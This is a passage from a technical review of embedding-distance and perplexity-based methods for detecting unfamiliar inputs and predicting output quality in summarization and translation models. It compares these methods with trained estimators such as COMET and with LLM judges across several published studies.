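Ren and colleagues examined whether vocabulary could explain the low AUROC on the legal texts. They took 1,000 sentences from each set and counted the distinct words that also occur in a sample of the training data. The overlap was highest for the legal texts, at 48.8%, compared with 45.4% for the held-out sentences. When they combined the overlaps for runs of one to four words, the legal texts came second at 7.7%, behind the held-out sentences at 8.3% and ahead of the next set at 5.1%. They say only that this similarity to the training data might contribute to the low AUROC.

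The translation scores support this interpretation. The legal texts had the highest average BLEURT of all the sets, 0.781, and a BLEU of 53.8, against 41.8 for the held-out sentences. They were labeled "out-of-distribution" because they came from a different corpus, which in this case is a very poor guide to what the translator has learned. The training collection may have contained plenty of official prose, though the paper doesn't break down its contents. If the goal is to know when the translator is likely to do badly, the detector is right about these texts and the label is wrong. A law firm that has to send every legal text to a human translator would need to identify those texts however well the system translates them, and for that it would need a classifier trained on legal text.

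Legal sentences get low RMD scores partly because they resemble the training data and partly because they are unlike ordinary web text. If they were simply indistinguishable from the training data, the AUROC would be about 0.5, which is what plain input MD gives. Subtracting the background lowers it to 0.389. Replacing ParaCrawl with C4 sentences as the background lowered it further, to 0.269, although the distance to the training data hadn't changed. The two-dimensional example showed the same effect, with the lowest RMD on the side of the training mean that faces away from the background.

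On the other eight sets, RMD still performed much better than perplexity, COMET and Prism with either background. But both backgrounds are broad web crawls, so the experiment compares two similar choices. A narrow background, such as news alone, could give quite different results, and the paper doesn't test one for the summarizer.

The 2014 news set has a milder version of the labelling problem. Input RMD separates it from the held-out sentences with an AUROC of 0.798, which agrees with its label, but the translator did better on it (BLEURT 0.731) than on the held-out sentences.

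### Tests by a second group

Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) studied different models in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*. They used plain MD (no background) and robust density estimation, the variant that reduces the vectors to a few components before fitting the Gaussian. For comparison, they trained ensembles of five models per task and measured each ensemble's uncertainty.

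The translation models were two versions of mBART, a multilingual model, one fine-tuned to translate English into German and the other English into Russian. Each model received four kinds of unfamiliar input: English sentences with shuffled tokens, French sentences, transcripts of read-aloud books, and Reddit comments. The probability score in the table is similar to perplexity and averages over the candidate translations the model considered.

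| Translator | Unfamiliar input | Input MD | Output MD | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Shuffled tokens | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| German | French | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| German | Book transcripts | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| German | Reddit | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Russian | Shuffled tokens | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Russian | French | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Russian | Book transcripts | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
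| Russian | Reddit | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

Input MD did best in all four German comparisons. Probability can fail badly on French input because the German translator often copied French sentences unchanged and gave the copies a high probability. As with the copyright notice, the model was confident in an output that is useless to the reader. For one quotation, the probability-based uncertainty was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while MD gave 0.97. Ensembles didn't reliably fix this. Seven of the 14 ensemble scores fell below 0.5 on French input, and the best reached 0.86.

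The Russian results are much less favourable, and input MD did worse than the simple probability score on three of the four inputs. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe the shortfall on French and Reddit as slight, but the gap on French is 0.74 against 0.87. Robust density estimation was better on the book transcripts (1.00) and worse on French (0.63). The paper doesn't explain why the two translators differ. One possible reason is the training data, since the Russian model had 62 million sentence pairs and the German model 5.9 million. A larger and more mixed collection may produce a wider Gaussian, in which odd inputs stand out less. RMD might also have closed the gap, because its subtraction is meant to remove variation that all text shares, but Vazhentsev and colleagues didn't test it.

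The near-perfect scores on book transcripts may be partly due to capitalization. The sample transcripts in the paper are entirely in capital letters, which a one-line rule could detect.

For summarization, Vazhentsev and colleagues fine-tuned BART separately on four datasets of BBC news (XSum), emails with their subject lines, film reviews, and debate arguments. They then tested each summarizer on the other three datasets and on shuffled versions of its own. Input MD scored between 0.87 and 1.00 in all 16 settings, even though the debate summarizer had only 1,626 training examples, which is few for estimating a covariance matrix. The probability score got at least 0.67 in every setting for the other three summarizers, but for the film-review summarizer it got 0.22 on emails, 0.34 on debates and 0.23 on BBC news, meaning that the model was usually more confident on those texts than on film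 reviews.

Emails, reviews and news differ from one another about as much as Ren's far-shift sets differ from BBC articles, so these results confirm the earlier findings only for far shifts, the easier case. The study did not test a closer dataset like CNN/DailyMail, which contains the same kind of text as the BBC articles but from another publisher.

The texts labeled unfamiliar were, however, translated worse. The German translator's BLEU fell from about 31 on familiar news to 11 on Reddit comments and 9 on shuffled sentences, unlike the legal texts, where an unfamiliar label went with better output. The distance scores were also quick to compute. On one German test, computing MD took about 152 seconds, compared with 834 for ordinary generation and 9,533 for the ensembles.

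### Input or output vectors

In Ren's results, RMD worked better on outputs for summaries and on inputs for translations. Ren and colleagues suggest this may be because failed summaries often repeat themselves or have nothing to do with the article, so they look very different from the reference summaries, and the output score reflects that difference. They did not test this explanation. A direct test would compare the output scores of failed and sound summaries of the same type of article.

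In the paper's own results, the pattern looks smaller than the summary suggests. For summarization, output RMD clearly leads only on the two news sets, and input and output RMD are within 0.004 of each other on the far-shift sets. For translation, input RMD leads on eight of nine sets, but by no more than 0.034. With plain MD, the output score leads on eight of the nine instead. This reversal seems to have more to do with the background than with the translations, and an explanation based on how translations fail would have to account for it.

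Vazhentsev and colleagues found a different pattern for summaries. Input MD beat output MD in nine of their 16 settings, tied in five and lost in two. One of the losses came from a summarizer trained on XSum, as Ren's was, and tested on film reviews (0.87 for inputs against 0.95 for outputs). For translation, input MD won in all eight settings, often by a wide margin. The evidence for using input vectors in translation is therefore fairly good, but the better choice for summaries seems to depend on the datasets.

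### Limits of one average and one Gaussian

All of these scores reduce a text to the average of its token vectors. Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried taking the largest value in each coordinate and using all the layers of the encoder, but averaging the last layer was the most stable choice. On the book transcripts for the Russian translator, the average scored 0.86, against 0.63 for the maximum.

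*AP-OOD* (2026) uses a toy example to show that averaging token vectors can hide the difference between familiar and strange text. Suppose a familiar sentence has two tokens with vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a strange one has (5, 0) and (−5, 0). Both average to (0, 0), so any score computed from the average is the same for both. The paper proposes attention pooling, which replaces the equal weights of the average with learned ones. Token vectors in real texts would rarely cancel out so exactly, and the high AUROCs on far-shift text suggest that most strange documents do move the average.

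The other simplification in MD is to treat the training vectors as a single Gaussian cluster, and *Rainproof* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) reports that this assumption doesn't hold for text generators. If a translator's training data contain separate clusters of news and official prose, the mean lies between them, and a sentence that belongs to neither cluster can score as more typical than actual news or official prose. The nearest-neighbour score doesn't need this assumption, but with its untuned setting it beat RMD in only one of Ren's ten summarization comparisons, scoring 0.887 against 0.828 on CNN/DailyMail inputs.

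## Combining distance with perplexity to decide when to abstain

A product that hides its worst outputs has to rank them by quality. Perplexity was poor at recognizing unfamiliar texts, but it does carry some information about quality. Ren and colleagues found that it carries less on some kinds of unfamiliar text, and they tried to compensate by adding distance to perplexity.

### How perplexity holds up on unfamiliar text

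For the BBC summarizer, Kendall's tau between perplexity and the human ratings was 0.256 on XSum, 0.186 on CNN/DailyMail, 0.081 on the Reddit stories and 0.068 on the SAMSum chats. At 0.068, perplexity ordered only about 53% of the pairs of chat summaries correctly. With 100 ratings per dataset, the standard error of tau is about 0.07, so the true values for Reddit and the chats could easily be zero. The drop from XSum to the chats is about two standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

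The translator's test sets have 1,000 sentences each, and BLEURT measures translation quality. Perplexity's tau was 0.309 on held-out sentences from the training collection and between 0.222 and 0.227 on the Koran, medical, software and subtitle sets. Ren and colleagues describe a decline in tau as the data become less familiar, with the Reddit comments, at 0.341, as an exception. The three news sets are also exceptions. Input RMD scored them as unfamiliar, yet perplexity's tau on them was 0.337 to 0.375, higher than on the held-out sentences. How well perplexity predicts quality seems to depend on the kind of text as well as its distance from the training data.

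Perplexity ranked translations better than any distance score did within the same test set, even where perplexity was weakest. On the Koran, input RMD had a tau of −0.071, slightly worse than guessing. But on summaries of far-shift text, output RMD scored well above perplexity, with a tau of 0.214 on the Reddit stories and 0.314 on the chats.

Darrin and colleagues saw a similar weakening in other translation models. They used the average log-probability of the output, which ranks outputs the same way as perplexity. Its correlation with BLEU was 0.28 on familiar sentences and 0.06 on unfamiliar ones. Its correlation with BERTScore, which compares a translation and its reference through a language model's vectors, fell from 0.25 to −0.23.

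### Noise in the data and lack of data

Ren and colleagues use a distinction from earlier work on classifiers to explain why perplexity and distance might complement each other. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, an article may have many good one-sentence summaries, and more training wouldn't change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, so more data could reduce it. They interpret perplexity as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and distance as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

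*On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021) illustrates the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with three predictions for a choice among three words. If every prediction gives each word a probability of one third, the predictions agree, and the uncertainty is aleatoric because the choice itself is open. If each prediction gives 0.98 to a different word, the uncertainty is epistemic. Averaging the predictions gives one third for each word in both cases, so telling them apart requires the separate predictions. A product that runs a single model would have only one confident prediction in the second case. Perplexity doesn't capture this disagreement either, which may be how a copyright notice gets a high probability.

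The results of Ren and colleagues support treating the scores as complementary, but they are weaker evidence that distance measures unfamiliarity and perplexity measures noise. If perplexity measured only noise in the data, it shouldn't react much to unfamiliar text, yet it separated Reddit stories from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.909. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) similarly objects that the entropy of a model's next-word probabilities doesn't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. Output RMD doesn't isolate unfamiliarity either, since it can react to a failed summary as well as to an unfamiliar subject. Ren and colleagues didn't run a direct test, which would add training data from a new source and check whether distance falls while perplexity levels off at the noise that remains.

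*To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026), a study of text classifiers, still lists MD as an epistemic measure. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) argues that separating the two kinds of uncertainty is often complex and that practical applications typically don't require it. That seems right for abstention, where the scores only need to be wrong about different outputs. When Ren and colleagues plotted quality against both scores, neither separated good outputs from bad on its own, and the two together separated them better.

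### Adding ranks

One can't simply add the raw scores, because RMD can run into the hundreds while perplexity often stays in single digits. Ren and colleagues therefore convert each score to a percentile rank,

$$\text{PR}(x) = \frac{R(x)}{N} \times 100$$

where $R(x)$ is the position of $x$ when the $N$ scores are sorted from lowest to highest. They add the percentile rank of perplexity to that of RMD, and a high sum predicts a bad output. Suppose a summarizer has written five summaries:

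| Summary | Perplexity | RMD | Percentile ranks | Rank sum | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 250 | 20 + 80 | 100 | 0.6 |
| B | 1.3 | 400 | 40 + 100 | 140 | 0.2 |
| C | 1.6 | −60 | 60 + 20 | 80 | 0.8 |
| D | 2.0 | 10 | 80 + 40 | 120 | 0.8 |
| E | 2.4 | 90 | 100 + 60 | 160 | 0.4 |

Summary B is like the copyright notice, with a low perplexity and a very high RMD. It ranks as the second most trustworthy of the five by perplexity alone, but the second least trustworthy by rank sum. In the real data, both copyright-notice cases (the creek story and the skull-shaped crisp) were among the three CNN/DailyMail articles with the highest rank sums.

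The second combination is a linear regression that predicts quality as a weighted sum of perplexity, input RMD and output RMD. Ren and colleagues trained it on a random tenth of the data, with ROUGE-1 as the target for summaries and BLEURT for translations.

The next table gives the Kendall's tau correlation with quality for perplexity alone and for the rank sum. The rank sum uses output RMD for summaries and input RMD for translations.

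| Task | Test set | Perplexity | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | XSum | 0.256 | 0.250 |
| | CNN/DailyMail | 0.186 | 0.350 |
| | Reddit stories | 0.081 | 0.168 |
| | SAMSum chats | 0.068 | 0.237 |
| | All four | 0.300 | 0.415 |
| Translations | Held-out sentences | 0.309 | 0.321 |
| | News, 2014 | 0.337 | 0.361 |
| | News discussions (development) | 0.352 | 0.351 |
| | News discussions (test) | 0.375 | 0.410 |
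| | Law | 0.389 | 0.382 |
| | Medical | 0.224 | 0.230 |
| | Koran | 0.222 | 0.161 |
| | Software | 0.225 | 0.154 |
| | Subtitles | 0.227 | 0.261 |
| | Reddit comments | 0.341 | 0.354 |
| | All ten | 0.286 | 0.361 |

Combining helped most on CNN/DailyMail, where output RMD alone had a tau of 0.177 and the sum did much better than either part. On XSum, distance added nothing. On the Koran and software sets, the sum was clearly worse than perplexity because distance tended slightly to rank worse translations higher but still had half the weight. On the chats, perplexity was nearly useless and lowered the sum below output RMD alone (0.237 against 0.314). Gains were larger on the pooled data than within most single test sets, partly because distance separates the datasets, which differ in average quality.

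Adding more distance scores doesn't help. When Ren and colleagues summed the ranks of perplexity, input RMD and output RMD, the pooled tau fell to 0.401 for summaries and 0.311 for translations, presumably because two of the three ranks then came from distance. The regression, which learns its own weights, got 0.422 and 0.352. But it uses the same weights for every text, and its tau on software was only 0.119. For summaries, it had the highest pooled agreement with the human raters, although it was trained on ROUGE-1.

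### What each combination needs in deployment

These experiments rank outputs within a finished test set. A live product receives one text at a time, so it has to store the scores of a reference batch and rank each new output against them. With the five summaries above as the batch, a new summary with a perplexity of 1.4 and an RMD of 120 exceeds two of the five stored perplexities and three of the five stored RMDs, so its rank sum is 40 + 60 = 100.

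The contents of the batch affect which summaries are shown. If the batch contains only BBC articles, almost every forum thread and chat will have a higher RMD than anything in it and get the maximum distance rank of 100. Perplexity alone then determines which of their summaries are shown, and it is least accurate at ranking these summaries. Including a realistic share of unfamiliar text in the batch avoids this. The batch doesn't need quality labels, but someone has to guess what users will send.

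Training the regression requires outputs scored against reference texts or by human raters, and some of these outputs must come from shifted data. A regression trained only on XSum's BBC articles would give distance little weight, because output RMD had a tau of only 0.053 on that dataset. Ren and colleagues appear to have drawn the tenth of the data they used for training from the same mixture of datasets as the test examples, but a product that receives a new kind of text has no scored examples of it to train on.

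Perplexity also requires a finished output, so a product can't use either combination to abstain before the model writes a summary. It could still refuse texts with an extreme input RMD immediately and use the combined score for the rest.

### The quality-abstention curve

Ren and colleagues use the quality-abstention curve to measure how abstention affects the outputs users see. For each abstention rate $\alpha$, they remove the fraction $\alpha$ of outputs with the worst predicted quality and plot the average quality of the rest. A curve that rises early means the score removes bad outputs before good ones.

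The five summaries have an average rating of 0.56. At an abstention rate of 40%, the product withholds two of them. Filtering by perplexity removes D and E and leaves an average of 0.53, which is lower than with no filter. Filtering by RMD removes A and B and leaves 0.67. Filtering by the rank sum removes B and E and leaves 0.73, the highest average that removing any two can give.

The area under the curve condenses all abstention rates into one number:

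| Score | Summaries, human rating | Summaries, ROUGE-1 | Translations, BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.458 | 0.221 | 0.627 |
| Input RMD | 0.466 | 0.214 | 0.623 |
| Output RMD | 0.474 | 0.221 | 0.618 |
| Rank sum | 0.478 | 0.228 | 0.647 |
| Regression | 0.481 | 0.229 | 0.645 |

Both combinations outperform perplexity and each individual distance score on all three measures. They also do slightly better than COMET, which scored 0.644 on translations.

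The paper gives no area for random removal or for perfect removal, so the step from 0.458 to 0.478 could be a large share of the possible improvement or a small one. Random removal leaves the average quality unchanged, so its curve is a flat line at the average human rating, which is 0.537 over the four summarization sets. Over the full range of abstention rates, the area under that line is also 0.537, which is higher than the best score in the table. The published areas therefore probably cover only part of the range, and the paper doesn't say which part.

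### Which texts go first

Ren and colleagues also counted how many examples from each dataset remain as more are removed by rank sum. Among the summaries, the Reddit stories and chats are removed first. Almost all the CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries remain until the abstention rate passes 30%, and XSum lasts longest. Among the translations, the Koran, Reddit comments and subtitles are removed first, and the legal texts and held-out sentences last. Keeping the legal texts is the right decision, since they have the best translations.

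In both tasks the order roughly follows the average quality of the datasets. This is useful in a product that receives a similar mixture of texts, but a crude filter could also achieve a lot. Removing all the Reddit stories and chats, which make up half of the summarization pool, would raise the average human rating from 0.537 to 0.661 without comparing any two summaries of the same kind of text.

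For summaries, output RMD beat perplexity at almost every abstention rate. For translations, perplexity was the better single score up to a rate of about 65%, and RMD was better above that. Ren and colleagues interpret this as distance being better at removing far-shift text and perplexity at removing near-shift text. But if so, distance should do better at low rates, when the most unfamiliar sentences are removed.

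Another possible explanation is that the two filters keep different kinds of sentences at high abstention rates. A strict perplexity filter probably keeps many software texts and subtitles, on which the translator is overconfident, while a strict RMD filter keeps mainly legal and other familiar sentences. Few products could reasonably withhold two thirds of their translations, so perplexity is the more practical choice when only one score can be used.

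### Tests with other models

Darrin and colleagues compared abstaining based on distance alone with abstaining based on the translation model's own probabilities. They set each filter to let through about 80% of familiar sentences and applied it to a mixture of familiar and shifted text, such as medical documents and parliamentary proceedings. Without a filter, the average BLEU was 46.2. The MD filter removed 36.5% of the sentences and lowered the average to 45.4, while the probability filter removed 21.1% and raised it to 50.9. When the shift was to a different language, such as Catalan for a Spanish model, both filters helped, but the probability filter still helped more.

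Later studies test a more elaborate combination, hybrid uncertainty quantification (HUQ). *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the methods that need training data. If the distance is below a threshold, HUQ treats the text as familiar and ranks the output by probability alone. Otherwise it uses a weighted sum of the probability rank and the distance rank. The threshold, the weight and the reference batch come from held-out data with quality scores. This design fits the finding that distance added nothing on XSum.

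Combining distance with perplexity didn't work well in *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which compared HUQ with the plain probability of the whole output. With ROUGE-L as the measure of quality, HUQ with output RMD scored 0.25 on German-English translation, against 0.44 for probability, and 0.35 against 0.45 on French-English. On XSum, HUQ and probability scored about the same by ROUGE-L (0.13 and 0.12), but HUQ was worse by BERTScore (−0.04 and 0.16). RMD alone scored only 0.01 on German-English, so HUQ was combining a fair predictor with one that was close to noise.

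Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, got better results by changing the distance. They computed an RMD for every output token at each layer of the model and trained a regression to turn these into one quality score. They then combined that score with the probability of the whole output, either by adding it to the regression or through HUQ. The results below are for summaries by the open model Llama 3.1 8B, with quality measured by ROUGE-L. They are on a normalized scale where random removal scores 0 and perfect removal scores 1.

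| Score | XSum | SAMSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | −0.343 | 0.452 | 0.021 |
| Perplexity | −0.384 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Distance regression | 0.389 | 0.338 | 0.138 |
| Distance regression with probability | 0.372 | 0.383 | 0.135 |
| HUQ | 0.395 | 0.486 | 0.126 |

On XSum, removing the least probable summaries was worse than removing summaries at random, and nearly all of HUQ's advantage came from the distance regression. HUQ clearly beat both of its parts only on SAMSum. On CNN/DailyMail, perplexity did best, and its lead was much wider with AlignScore, a model that checks whether a summary agrees with its source. With AlignScore, perplexity scored 0.242, HUQ scored 0.048, and the regression that includes probability scored 0.016.

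The 2025 study also tested the regression on a kind of text for which it had no quality scores in training. When trained on the other datasets, the regression with probability fell from 0.383 to 0.207 on SAMSum by ROUGE-L, less than half the score of probability alone. Part of that drop may come from its training target, which was AlignScore in this test. By AlignScore, it fell from 0.408 to 0.314 but still beat probability, which scored 0.218. HUQ fell less by ROUGE-L, from 0.486 to 0.413, but also ended up below probability.

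Other recent methods don't use the training data. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) describes CoCoA, which multiplies a score such as perplexity by the average disagreement between the output and several other outputs that the model samples for the same input. If the perplexity is 1.5 and the samples have an average similarity of 0.8 to the output, the disagreement is 0.2 and the combined score is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. CoCoA needs no reference batch or background collection, but the model has to generate several more outputs for every text.

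## Comparison with trained quality-estimation models

Perplexity and distance take almost no extra computation, whereas a quality-estimation model requires running a second network. In the translation experiments of Ren and colleagues, such a model predicted quality better than the combination of perplexity and distance on most single datasets, but worse on the pooled data.

### How the estimators are built

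COMET starts from XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pre-trained on text in about a hundred languages. Its developers add an output layer that produces one number, then fine-tune the network to predict the scores people gave to translations. Some versions also require a reference translation, but the one in Ren's comparison doesn't.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes two later members of the family, COMET-22 and the reference-free CometKiwi. Both were trained on human scores from the 2017 to 2019 rounds of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, and on another collection of scored translations. COMET-22 computes separate sentence embeddings for the source, the translation and the reference. CometKiwi processes the source and translation together, so self-attention can connect a word with its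 translation before the network produces a score.

COMET therefore relies on embeddings too, but unlike RMD it has learned from human scores which features of the vectors go with bad translations.

Prism uses no human scores. It computes perplexity in the usual way, but from the probabilities that a separate translation model assigns to the tokens of the existing translation. Suppose the generator is nearly certain of all four tokens in a stock phrase, so its own perplexity is close to 1. If Prism gives the same tokens probabilities of 1/10, 1/10, 1/5 and 1/2, the product is 1/1,000 and Prism's perplexity is about 5.6. The second model helps to the extent that it doesn't share the generator's biases.

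The entailment score for summaries is a natural language inference model's estimate of whether the summary (the hypothesis) follows from the article (the premise). Developers typically train these models on pairs of short texts that annotators have marked as entailment, contradiction or neither. The summary "All images are copyrighted" doesn't follow from a story about a man in a creek, so it should get a low score. A summary that misses the article's main point should still score high if it is faithful to the article.

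### What a second model costs

COMET uses the large version of XLM-RoBERTa, which applies about 300 million weights to each token. Because COMET processes both the source and the translation, it needs roughly 600 million multiplications per translated token. A translator the size of the original Transformer needs about 45 million per output token for each partial output it keeps, or 450 million if it keeps ten. By this rough count, checking a translation with COMET takes about as much arithmetic as producing it, whereas input and output RMD together take about a million multiplications per text. COMET can process all tokens in parallel, though, so the delay is shorter than the arithmetic suggests.

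Darrin and colleagues timed plain MD at 40 seconds for the one-off preparation and about three milliseconds for scoring.

Embedding distance avoids running a second model, but this advantage has shrunk since 2022 because generators have grown. COMET adds little computation to a generator with eight billion weights. COMET needs human scores for training, which are scarce for many languages, while distance needs the generator's training texts and some background text. Distance also needs the generator's internal vectors, and Darrin and colleagues point out that companies often release models behind an interface that hides them. A trained estimator can still be used in that case because it works with text alone.

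### Translations

The next table gives Kendall's tau with BLEURT for the English-French translator. The last column is the rank sum of perplexity and input RMD.

| Test set | COMET | Prism | Input RMD | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out sentences | 0.184 | 0.184 | 0.147 | 0.321 |
| News, 2014 | 0.397 | 0.329 | 0.091 | 0.361 |
| News discussions (development) | 0.402 | 0.337 | 0.049 | 0.351 |
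| News discussions (test) | 0.443 | 0.342 | 0.115 | 0.410 |
| Law | 0.324 | 0.179 | 0.197 | 0.382 |
| Medical | 0.253 | 0.188 | 0.013 | 0.230 |
| Koran | 0.359 | 0.192 | −0.071 | 0.161 |
| Software | 0.174 | 0.151 | −0.060 | 0.154 |
| Subtitles | 0.297 | 0.286 | 0.098 | 0.261 |
| Reddit comments | 0.414 | 0.370 | 0.083 | 0.354 |
| All ten | 0.336 | 0.301 | 0.195 | 0.361 |

COMET beats input RMD on every set and the rank sum on eight of ten. It loses to the rank sum on the held-out sentences and the legal texts, whose wording overlaps most with the translator's training data. On those two sets, the translator's own perplexity also does better than COMET. COMET's largest lead over the rank sum is on the Koran, where the distance half of the rank sum correlates weakly with quality in the wrong direction.

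The rank sum still leads on the pooled data, with a tau of 0.361 against COMET's 0.336, but its whole lead comes from pairs of sentences from different sets. Averaged over the ten separate sets, COMET has a tau of 0.325 and the rank sum 0.299. Each set has 1,000 sentences, so about nine in ten pooled pairs combine sentences from different sets, and the pooled tau mostly measures how well a score ranks, for example, a subtitle against a legal clause. The pooled values imply taus on those pairs of about 0.34 for COMET and 0.37 for the rank sum.

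The rank sum and COMET perform about equally well on the pooled problem, which resembles what a public translation service faces when it accepts any text. COMET's area under the quality-abstention curve is 0.644, only 0.003 below the rank sum's, and Prism's is 0.638. Ren and colleagues fairly call their lead over COMET marginal. The individual rows are more relevant to a publisher that translates only one kind of text, and they mostly favour COMET.

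### Summaries

For the BBC summarizer, with human ratings as the measure of quality, the taus are:

| Test set | Entailment | Output RMD | Perplexity + output RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 0.337 | 0.053 | 0.250 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.308 | 0.177 | 0.350 |
| Reddit stories | 0.226 | 0.214 | 0.168 |
| SAMSum chats | 0.132 | 0.314 | 0.237 |
| All four | 0.381 | 0.385 | 0.415 |

The entailment score predicts quality less well as the text moves away from BBC news, while output RMD predicts it better. This may be because entailment models learn from plain prose, and chats are full of half-sentences and speaker names. The summarizer also fails more visibly on chats, and output RMD is sensitive to such failures. On the pooled data, the two perform about equally well.

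The obvious next step is to combine entailment with output RMD, since each is strong where the other is weak. Ren and colleagues combined distance only with perplexity, not with entailment or COMET, so their results don't show whether adding distance to a trained estimator improves its predictions.

### What could tilt the comparison

These experiments use BLEURT to measure translation quality. Like COMET, BLEURT is a pre-trained language model fine-tuned on human scores of translations, so the two may make similar errors, which would make COMET look better than it is. The results of Darrin and colleagues suggest that the choice of quality measure can change which predictor looks better. COMET-QE, a reference-free version of COMET, had a correlation of 0.45 with reference-based COMET, 0.11 with BLEU and 0.09 with BERTScore. The correlations for MD were 0.06, 0.09 and 0.21, with the sign flipped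 so that a positive value means a useful predictor.

Scoring with BLEURT may also favour distance in the pooled comparison, because BLEURT compares each translation with a single reference. Religious verse can have many sound translations with very different wording. If BLEURT gives the whole Koran set low scores for that reason, a method gets credit merely for identifying the Koran as unusual. COMET doesn't use the reference, so its scores can't directly reflect that penalty. The Koran set has the lowest average BLEURT of the ten, at 0.491, and the use of a single reference may be part of the reason.

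The combinations also had an advantage, because their ranks and regression weights came from the same mixture of texts as the test. COMET scored each sentence separately and was not adapted to this translator.

English-French is also a favourable pair for both methods because it has plenty of parallel text and multilingual models cover it well. A language with few human ratings would probably reduce COMET's accuracy more than RMD's, but Ren and colleagues tested no other pair.

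The summary results have a different weakness, which is that each dataset has only 100 rated summaries. The standard error of the difference between two taus is therefore about 0.1, so the entailment score's lead of 0.28 on XSum is probably real, while output RMD's lead of 0.18 on the chats is a little under two standard errors. The pooled difference between them, 0.004, is not meaningful. The raters earned $0.80 per summary and had to read the article first. If they hurried, they would miss small factual errors, which the entailment score is supposed to catch.

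### Low AUROC in a quality estimator

The low AUROCs of COMET and Prism on unfamiliar text (0.435 to 0.724) don't necessarily mean that they estimate quality poorly, because a perfect quality estimator would also get a low AUROC on some of these sets. If the translator translates an outside source better than held-out sentences from its training collection, a good estimator should score the outside source higher, and its AUROC should usually fall below 0.5.

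BLEURT rates two of the nine outside sets, the 2014 news and the legal texts, above the held-out sentences. COMET's AUROCs on those two are 0.484 and 0.435, but they are above 0.5 on all seven sets that BLEURT rates lower. Prism's AUROCs split the same way. COMET's AUROC also roughly tracks how much worse the translations are than those of the held-out sentences. It is 0.514 and 0.525 on the two sets of news discussions, which are almost as well translated, and 0.632 on the Koran and 0.724 on the Reddit comments, where the translations are much worse. The clearest exception is the subtitles, which are badly translated but have an AUROC of only 0.518.

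The entailment score's 0.440 on CNN/DailyMail means that it was higher for those summaries than for the BBC ones more than half the time, although raters preferred the BBC ones. Many XSum references contain facts missing from the article, so the summarizer probably learned to add such facts. Its BBC summaries could therefore be less faithful and still read better.

Darrin and colleagues ran the same kind of test with other translation models. When the unfamiliar text was in another language, MD had an AUROC of 0.92 and COMET-QE 0.71. For new subjects, such as medical documents, the values were 0.78 and 0.73. They conclude that the two problems are related but different.

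### Estimators on harder text

Trained estimators can also be given text unlike their training data. The WMT25 evaluation task, organized by Lavie and colleagues, gives some idea of how they perform on it. The task covered 16 language pairs, many of them new to it. The organizers chose source texts that an automatic tool had marked as difficult, including stories and video transcripts, and used paragraph-like segments. Human annotators scored the output of about 20 translation systems per language pair.

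Lavie and colleagues used two measures of agreement with the annotators. Segment accuracy compares translations of the same passage and counts how often a metric agrees about which one is better or that they tie. Soft pairwise accuracy compares whole translation systems, taking into account how certain the difference between two systems is. These are the averages over the 14 language pairs that had references:

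| Scorer | Input besides the translation | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF (matching character sequences) | reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | source, reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| GEMBA-v2 (prompted GPT-4.1 mini) | source | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| MetricX-25-QE (fine-tuned Gemma 3) | source | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| Sentinel-cand | nothing | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| GPT-4.1 with a standard prompt | source | 0.849 | 0.489 |
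| CometKiwi | source | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| UvA-MT (model likelihood) | source | 0.466 | 0.464 |
| Sentinel-src | source, without the translation | 0.509 | 0.193 |

CometKiwi, a leading reference-free metric in 2022, performed worse than chrF, which only counts matching strings of characters. It also performed slightly worse than Sentinel-cand, a probe that the organizers included to test how well a model can do without the source. CometKiwi and Sentinel-cand were trained on different data, so the comparison between them isn't clean, but the result still suggests that CometKiwi makes little use of the source.

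Lavie and colleagues call the strength of the simple metrics surprising and suggest several causes, including difficult texts, long segments, fewer segments per language and a wider range of languages. Because these all changed at once, the task can't show how much of the drop is due to unfamiliar subject matter. The newer MetricX-25-QE, which has a larger base model and training scores up to 2023, did better than CometKiwi but worse than chrF. String metrics need a reference translation, so they can't be used in a live product, where none exists.

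Another problem, particularly for trained metrics, is that some developers tune their translation systems to score well on them, which inflates those systems' scores. To address this, Lavie and colleagues repeated the system-level analysis on a selection of translation systems, and COMET-22's result rose from 0.709 to 0.770 while chrF's hardly changed. Developers could also tune their systems for a low RMD, though they have little reason to do so yet.

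Research teams built challenge sets to expose weaknesses in the metrics, and these sets showed that current metrics can give high scores to fluent text that has nothing to do with the source. Such text is the translation equivalent of the copyright notice, and a distance score might catch it.

### Language models as judges

GPT-4.1, with a fixed prompt and no fine-tuning, ranked whole systems better than any other scorer in the table. At the segment level it was only slightly better than CometKiwi, and Claude 4, another general-purpose model, scored 0.352, compared with 0.833 at the system level. The system-level score is the relevant one for choosing a translation provider, because quality can be averaged over many passages, but deciding whether to show a single translation depends on segment-level accuracy. Careful prompting seems to matter, since GEMBA-v2 did better than GPT-4.1 on segments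 despite using a smaller model. Newer language models may do better than these 2025 results.

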